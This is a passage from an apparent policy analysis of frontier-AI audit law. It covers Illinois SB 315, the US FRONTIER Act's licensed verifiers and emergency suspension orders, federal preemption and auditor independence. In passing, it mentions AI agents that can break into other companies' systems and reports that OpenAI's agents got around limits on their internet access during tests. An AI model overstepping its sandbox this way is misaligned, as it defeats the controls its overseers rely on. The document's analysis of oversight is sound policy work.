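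The developer makes the redactions itself, and the auditor has no formal say in them. The developer can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

The attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and the act lets the company keep the redactions even if either office asks to see the report. This is a serious weakness. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have let its attorney general demand the full report, and EU regulators get the full text of platform audits. The Illinois act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. But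 an official who has seen only the redacted version may not know that a lawsuit is worth bringing.

### What the audit measures

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports about new models, regular summaries of internal risks, and misleading statements. It does not cover section 15, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A developer that reported an incident a month late could therefore still get a clean audit, unless its framework promised to report on time. Law firms often describe the audit more broadly. For example, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the whole act.

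Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance audit. In the example, the auditor might take a sample of 400 alerts and find that employees took longer than a day to review 60 of them. It would have to decide whether a failure rate of 15% is a "material" deviation, and would probably conclude that it is. It would not have to ask whether 24 hours is soon enough to stop an agent that can break into another company's systems in an afternoon, or whether the monitoring system detects the most dangerous behaviour.

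The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" because it evaluates neither the model's capabilities nor the adequacy of its safeguards. The act's text supports this reading. The framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model, but an auditor only needs to check that the company carried out the review it described. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives a more generous account, in which AI audits make companies substantiate their judgements about model safety and verify that their safeguards work.

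The assessment of internal controls could go further than checking whether the company kept its promises, because the auditor has to judge how well the company is organised. Latham & Watkins suggest that this could include whether it has a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and procedures for passing urgent concerns upwards. An auditor might find that the safety officer can't delay a release, which would be important for readers to know even if the company had kept every promise.

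The ban on misleading statements might also bring the auditor closer to judging safety. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and because the ban is in section 10, the auditor has to check compliance with it. If a company claimed publicly that its filters reliably block requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor would need to look at the evidence that they do so reliably. A cautious auditor may prefer to check only that someone in the company approved the statement, though.

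Vague commitments by developers limit what the audits can achieve. The NYU Stern center quotes one developer's commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find the developer had broken. The center suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. This guidance would help with audit methods, but the agency could not use it to make a company promise more.

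### After a bad report

The act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or to explain why it rejects them. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons for any recommendation they reject. In Illinois, the developer with the late reviews could publish the report, ignore a recommendation to hire more reviewers, and receive the same recommendation the next year.

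A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law whether or not an auditor notices. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same penalties apply to a developer that doesn't get an audit, doesn't publish a compliant report, or makes misleading statements. This makes Illinois stricter than New York City, where an employer's audit can reveal a large disparity without showing a breach of the audit law.

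A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU AI Act would allow a fine of up to €15 million for a company of that size. But the Illinois act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of the 60 late reviews as a separate violation, the maximum would be $178 million. A court might well find that excessive and treat them as one continuing failure.

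Only the attorney general can sue under the act, which creates no power to order a model off the market. Akerman considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use a violation to support other claims, such as one under consumer protection law. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. An audit report showing that employees missed a published deadline 60 times would give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case.

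The developer also has to be careful about how it describes the audit, because it writes the public summary itself and has an incentive to emphasise the favourable findings. If the report lists a material deviation, a claim that the auditor "confirmed our compliance" would probably be misleading. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence would be difficult for a company whose auditor had already reported the deviation to it.

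Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. The act does not require a company to publish a trial audit, and the company could use the results to hire more reviewers or to remove the promises it was failing to keep.

### Changing the promise

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time without anyone's approval. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't set a standard for judging the justification.

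The developer in the example could therefore replace "within 24 hours" with "within 10 days" and explain that the number of alerts had grown faster than its staff. The change wouldn't excuse the 60 reviews that were already late, but the next auditor would presumably check later reviews against the new deadline. For up to 30 days after the change, the public could still be reading the old deadline.

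As the act stands, a developer can improve its audit results by lowering its own standard, and the auditor has no duty to point this out. Developers need some freedom to revise their plans, because a test that was useful for last year's model may be pointless for this year's, and a company that could never withdraw a commitment would make fewer of them. Publication also gives employees, journalists and competitors a chance to object. But requiring the auditor to list every change that weakened a safeguard, and to give an opinion on the company's reasons, would have added little burden.

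### How the bill passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed the first of four Senate amendments on May 11, 2026, the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. The five senators who voted no were Republicans, the Springfield Business Journal reported, but other Republicans in both chambers joined as sponsors. The House did not amend the bill, so Pritzker signed the version the Senate passed.

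CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. These amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, and Anthropic. Legislators also added the clause ruling out private lawsuits and delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028, although the act still takes effect in 2027.

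Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill throughout. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models become more powerful. OpenAI's reasons had more to do with making laws uniform. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that a national framework would be best, but that states can create a de facto national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to NPR Illinois.

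That argument explains support for the parts of the bill that copy California and New York better than it explains support for the audit, which neither state requires. Both companies already published safety frameworks and worked with outside testers, so they had less to fear from an audit than a developer that did neither. The audit is also fairly comfortable for a large developer, because the auditor checks the company against its own plan and the company would earn back the maximum penalty within hours.

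### The case against the audit

Most trade groups opposed the audit clause because they thought the auditing profession it relies on did not exist yet. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked Pritzker to follow Virginia and Connecticut and first study whether credible auditors and standards exist. It warned that the audits could otherwise become "process for process's sake". The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* asked Illinois to wait and see how California's and New York's laws worked. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote, and its chief executive described the regime as "all liability and no standards".

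NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. It also criticised a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk. Neither is in the enacted text, so these complaints may refer to an earlier draft. The objection about penalties is stronger, because Illinois makes no exception for companies that cannot find an auditor. The EU's Code of Practice lets a company go ahead without an outside evaluator if a proper search fails.

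Didech replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the work, and had found specialist firms and large accounting firms that could. A better answer is that this audit needs fewer standards than its critics suggested, because the Illinois auditor mostly compares a company's records with its published promises. Sampling logs to see whether employees met a deadline, for example, is ordinary audit work. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade group, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety, but that would be true of an adequacy assessment rather than of this comparison.

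The audit's narrow scope could also mislead people. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Megan Stokes of CCIA told Capitol News Illinois in November that the audit could become a "security blanket", which people treat as a seal of approval for things the auditor didn't examine. She is right about the risk, and the required summary could make it worse if companies write it as advertising. This is a reason to require auditors to state prominently what they didn't cover. The act doesn't do this, though a careful reader may be able to work it out from the description of methods.

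### Courts and federal rules

Opponents may still challenge the law in court, and Akerman considers three possible arguments. The first is that compulsory publication violates free speech, but courts are usually lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose plain facts, and these reports describe procedures, not opinions. The second is that terms such as "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight" are too vague, though courts apply that objection less strictly to civil laws. The third is that Illinois is in effect regulating the whole country, since a developer can't easily run a separate safety programme for one state. But the Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws on that ground if they don't favour local businesses.

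Akerman thinks politics may matter more than these arguments. Colorado repealed its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, after years of industry pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. The governor of Illinois strongly supports the state's law, and two of the largest developers also support it.

The act also lets developers comply by following federal rules. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document is substantially equivalent, the emergency management agency must designate it, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, unlike similar clauses in California and New York, the Illinois clause accepts federal rules only if they also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White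 House document that six companies signed in September mentions external auditors, but it is voluntary and would not meet this condition.

A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act. The state's attorney general could therefore penalise a breach even if federal officials chose to ignore it. Congress could remove this safeguard by overriding state law. In November, Pritzker asked Congress to build on the state laws instead.

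## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further than Illinois by requiring the largest AI developers to hire outsiders to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. It would also let the federal government suspend a dangerous model, and it would override state audit rules for frontier developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, days after news of the OpenAI break-in. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. The sponsors split the draft into separate bills because a single bill might have had to go to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

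### Two kinds of outside check

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Its financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly compliance audit |
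| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably all be in the top tier. A start-up that has spent billions on training but sold little would find the federal audit harder to avoid than the Illinois one, because the federal revenue threshold is $50 million over three years. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

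The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, with some improvements. The auditor can talk to staff and examine systems as well as read documents. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so a company couldn't pass by promising almost nothing. It could still weaken any promise that went beyond the minimum if it published a justification within 30 days.

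The bill is inconsistent about who sees the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only the redacted version, even if they ask for the report. Another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. If the second clause prevails, the Under Secretary would see the full report, but the Attorney General, who would bring any federal lawsuit, might not.

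An independent verification organisation (IVO) has a broader job. It must continuously assess whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. If a company promised to review alerts about its AI agents within 24 hours, an IVO would have to consider whether that was soon enough.

The company must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, personnel and systems. The company can impose security rules, but they must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any significant limits the company placed on its access.

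The IVO reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks justify doing so. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate changes before the government sees the findings. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a federal or participating state official thinks the company has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days.

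### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

To apply this literally, an assessor would have to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to each kind of catastrophe with its safeguards in place, and how much harm would result. It would also have to estimate the benefits, allow for the chance that they don't happen, and express everything in the same unit, probably money.

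Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the IVO's only serious worry is that it could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport regulators use, the deaths would count as a $13 trillion loss. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 500, the expected loss is $26 billion and the model fails, but no existing test could distinguish between those two probabilities.

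The benefits are hard to estimate too. The assessor has to decide whether to count all the benefits of using the model or only those people couldn't get from last year's model or a competitor's, which may be a small fraction of the total. The bill doesn't settle this. IVOs will mostly employ safety specialists, not economists, so they would probably start from the developer's forecast.

The definition also favours the developer. It seems to count all of a model's benefits but only those harms from single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Thousands of separate frauds would not count against a model, whatever they cost in total. The definition sets no upper limit on the risk either. If the developer in the example expected $2 trillion in benefits, its model would pass even with a 1 in 10 chance of causing the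 epidemic.

The standard also does not require every sensible precaution. A $5 million safeguard that cut the chance of the epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would reduce the expected loss by $6.5 billion. But the developer would meet the standard without it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would also depend on whether the developer had rejected any safeguard that cost little compared with the harm it would prevent.

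There is a case for a broad standard. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification organisations across the US, praised the bill for setting one public standard without writing a specific testing method into law. A fixed limit on the number of hacking tasks a model may complete, for example, would be out of date within months. Counting benefits also prevents an assessor from rejecting a very useful model over a tiny risk.

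The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for the assessments, and could use them to replace the broad comparison of risks and benefits with narrower questions, such as how long a skilled attacker would need to get past a model's filters. IVOs would probably do this anyway, examining the safeguards closely and taking the benefits as given.

### How a verifier loses its licence

To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check that companies carry them out, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Applicants propose their own methods, as IVOs in California will, but under the FRONTIER Act every plan has to serve the same legal standard. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and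 that every element of its plan is adequate.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan turns out to be materially misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan or breaks its other duties, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models failed because the developer didn't carry it out.

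This gives an IVO a strong reason to report faults, because a clean report on a model that later fails could put it out of business. But it also gives the IVO a reason to recommend too much. If the model fails, the IVO loses its licence if the developer followed all its recommendations, but not if the developer ignored them. The safest policy for an IVO is therefore to write a long list of demanding recommendations, including some it doesn't expect the developer to follow. The Under Secretary would then have to work out which ones matter.

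Commercial pressure works in the other direction. The developer chooses its IVO, and there may be fewer than ten developers in the top tier, so an IVO that lost a client for being too strict would lose revenue immediately, whereas a model it approved might not fail visibly for years. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, so the bill doesn't rely entirely on a disaster to expose a bad assessment. But a vague standard makes failure hard to prove. An IVO that had accepted the 1 in 1,000 estimate could insist that it was right even if a second assessor put the risk at 1 in 500. The Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations have one.

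The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill removes most other threats. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost a data centre in an AI cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even for wilful misconduct. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports, but sets fines only for developers.

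Immunity should help persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. But it goes too far by protecting even an IVO that was grossly careless. A limit on damages would have encouraged firms to enter while keeping them liable up to that limit.

### After the report

If an IVO finds a weakness, it must recommend the corrective actions needed to meet the standard. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do to implement them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The company must send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the original report.

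The bill doesn't clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations. A very large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, for each day the violation continues, if it doesn't hire an IVO, refuses access, misses a reporting deadline or makes a material misrepresentation in its response. That list doesn't include ignoring a recommendation, so a company that replied on time and honestly said it would do very little would probably have met its obligations.

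Two phrases in the bill suggest that developers might have to do more than respond to recommendations. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations", but requires nothing more than a response. Section 3 tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An ambitious Under Secretary could read this as permission to make some recommendations binding on developers. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it refers only to corrective action by an IVO that is about to lose its licence. Even under the broader reading, a developer that broke the new rule might not face a fine, because the bill's fines cover breaches of particular subsections.

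The public could find out that an IVO had recommended a fix, but not that the company had refused it. The company must publish the redacted assessment report, including the recommendations, but does not have to publish its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response. The IVO's reports and supporting materials in the Under Secretary's files are also exempt from freedom of information requests.

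Faults that appear between reports follow a faster procedure. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary within seven days. The company then has seven days to respond. This could matter a lot for models that gain new capabilities after release, but again the company only has to describe what it will do.

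### Emergency orders

If the IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and can issue an order against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO.

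A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there isn't time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

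A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force. If a developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order.

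The orders would extend to modified versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

Several rules protect developers from misuse of this power. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent, must decide within 14 days on a developer's request to lift it, and must tell Congress about every order within three days. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but normally cannot overturn a provisional one. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes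 the government's power more predictable, but a president who thought the Secretary was too slow could not use another emergency law.

### Too serious to ignore, not yet an emergency

Many faults that an IVO finds will be serious but won't threaten an immediate catastrophe. Suppose an IVO finds in March that a developer's AI agents can get around the limits on their internet access during tests, as OpenAI's did in July. It recommends running the tests on machines with no outside connection until the developer has repaired the limits. The developer answers that this would delay its next model, and that it will repair them by September. The IVO gives its opinion that this response is inadequate, and the Under Secretary receives it in April.

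The Under Secretary could order another assessment, which would probably reach the same conclusion. The developer would owe no fine, because it had answered truthfully and on time. The Secretary could suspend the tests only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to show in April that the fault was about to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The tests could therefore continue until September.

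Fathom supports the bill but asked Congress to fill this gap. It wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that officials can push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as a "visibility bill at heart" that comes with "a big stick". In the example, the Under Secretary would have plenty of information but could not issue an emergency order.

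The Secretary might try to stretch the emergency power, but a court would probably read it more narrowly. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster is years away. But this reading would make the word "imminent" almost redundant. The duty to refer imminent cases also implies that an IVO will find failures that are not imminent.

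The Under Secretary could also raise the minimum requirements for all safety frameworks, and a developer that broke the new requirements would risk fines. But the Under Secretary would have to write a general rule and invite public comment, which takes months and is a clumsy way to make one company disconnect its test machines.

It would be better to let the Under Secretary turn a recommendation into an order with a deadline once an IVO has found the company's response inadequate. A public official should decide, because a private firm with its licence at stake may ask for too much. The company could have the kind of hearing the bill already provides for emergency orders, where it could show that a recommendation was excessive or that a cheaper fix would work.

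### Overriding the states

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate companies that use AI, so New York City's bias audits could continue. California's registration rules would probably remain in force too, because they apply to auditors, not developers. But California couldn't adopt the mandatory assessments that its experts recommended in November.

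The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to existing laws, since Illinois could argue that obligations enacted in 2026 aren't new. But the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors clearly meant it to reach the three existing statutes.

The state rules would also disappear before the federal ones were ready. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, Section 9 would apply that day. The rules for licensing IVOs would be due at the end of December 2027, and the federal duties to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor would start on July 1, 2028. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take them on, possibly in 2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, that duty would never start. Illinois requires audits from January 2028. Congress could avoid this gap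 by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty begins.

The override was already the main controversy in the June draft, which would have overridden state laws on AI development more broadly, but only for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still criticising the three-year period on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The July bill's override is narrower but has no end date, so his point about time applies to it even more strongly.

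Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But an employee couldn't use this process to report that the company had misled its IVO, and the bill contains no protection against retaliation.

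OpenAI supports the requirement for outside assessment but had not endorsed the whole bill as of September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not backed a federal mandate of this kind before. An adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO is considerably more demanding than the Illinois audit that OpenAI also backed. But OpenAI would give up little control over its releases by accepting it, since the bill lets a company decline an IVO's advice in all but an emergency.

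### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, Saxena reported. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, and was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and from January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

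Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. On November 19 she released a summary of the new version, but not its text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would replace the override with "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face extra disclosure and audit rules if they let AI develop its own successors largely unsupervised (recursive self-improvement).

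Floor preemption removes the worst problem with the timing, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. The Illinois auditor has to check a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk and the federal compliance auditor doesn't, but only the federal auditor has a right to question staff. It isn't obvious which audit is stricter overall, and a developer might end up paying for both.

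Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that companies need a "harmonized national approach". The Illinois clause that accepts equivalent federal audits partly addresses this. If other states copied it, a developer could usually satisfy several governments with one audit, and states could still go further when Congress was slow to act.

Democratic majorities may not be enough to pass the bill. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and could veto it. Most legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January unless the current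 Congress passes it, so Trahan would have to introduce the new version as a fresh bill. Without Obernolte she could write stricter rules, but she would lose the Republican best placed to help find the votes she needs.

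## The auditors: competence, independence and access

From 2028, Illinois will require perhaps a dozen developers to hire an auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers with a harder job. These audits will produce accurate findings only if the auditors understand what they are examining, have access to it, and can report what they find without losing their next contract. No existing type of organisation is well placed to meet all three conditions.

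### Who could do the work

Accounting firms are the obvious choice for compliance audits because they have long experience checking companies' controls. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that these firms can hire technical staff but will struggle to incorporate knowledge of frontier models into a method that meets auditing standards.

Big professional firms also sell other services to the companies they check. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be auditing the company, and ignored signs of fraud. The consultancy Accenture may now have a similar conflict. In September Anthropic chose it as an embedded evaluator, which works inside the company, although Accenture already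 had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases didn't mention this.

Evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce know how to test what a model can do and how it misbehaves, but they have less experience certifying that a company followed a rule. They are mostly small nonprofits, and they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that this access, along with free use of AI products, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though it says it takes no other payment from them. Some evaluators also work as extra staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists designing specialised tests and adding capacity in busy periods among the uses of outside assessors. An evaluator that did this for a company could later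 have to audit its own tests.

The Illinois act bans only auditors with a financial interest in the companies they audit. The Malackowskis overstate the ban when they claim that it covers auditors who have research relationships with those companies. A regulator might still ask whether free computing worth a lot of money counts as a financial interest.

Product certifiers have the longest record of testing things that other people make. The first TÜV grew out of an association that German entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, and Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. But certifiers test products against standards, and few standards exist for AI so far. Certifiers are also in short supply in Europe, and TÜV Rheinland's work for the breast implant maker PIP shows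 that they can miss fraud.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. NAAIMES (2026), a network of these institutes, has published guidance for new third-party evaluators, mostly on running existing automated tests of what models can do. It should help them run those tests properly, but it doesn't explain how to judge a company's safeguards. Governments can also have trouble getting access to models, as when the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

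A team drawn from several of these groups could fill most of the gaps, and Illinois lets auditors subcontract, but the team would need to be large. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

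The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that outside assessments need to be effective. It calls for experts in fields ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and for audits that examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The center also warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

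### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution audits in India. Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

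They studied 473 plants over two years and picked 233 of them at random for the new system. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

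Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the false readings had more to do with incentives than with skill.

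The plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

### How much of this applies to AI

A developer that picks its auditor has the same kind of power over it as a Gujarat factory owner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

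Repeat checks can also expose bad AI audits, as the State Comptroller's second look at New York City's hiring audits did.

But a payment pool might achieve less for AI than it did in Gujarat, because some evaluators depend on developers more for access than for fees. METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, no matter who pays METR's staff. A pool would work better alongside a legal right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

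Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job. With a dozen developers and a handful of qualified teams, the same teams would keep auditing the same developers, though a developer couldn't drop a team for being strict.

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked because their results could be compared with a right answer. A second auditor could recount how many alerts a developer's staff reviewed late, or rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. An opinion that safeguards are adequate would be much harder to check, since two careful experts could disagree. The Gujarat reforms therefore suit the Illinois compliance audit better than the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment.

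The researchers also tested their changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much any one of them, such as the payment pool, would achieve if a legislature adopted it alone.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They asked leading developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. That could serve part of the purpose of the repeat checks in Gujarat, because each group would know that another might contradict it.

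### What different kinds of access reveal

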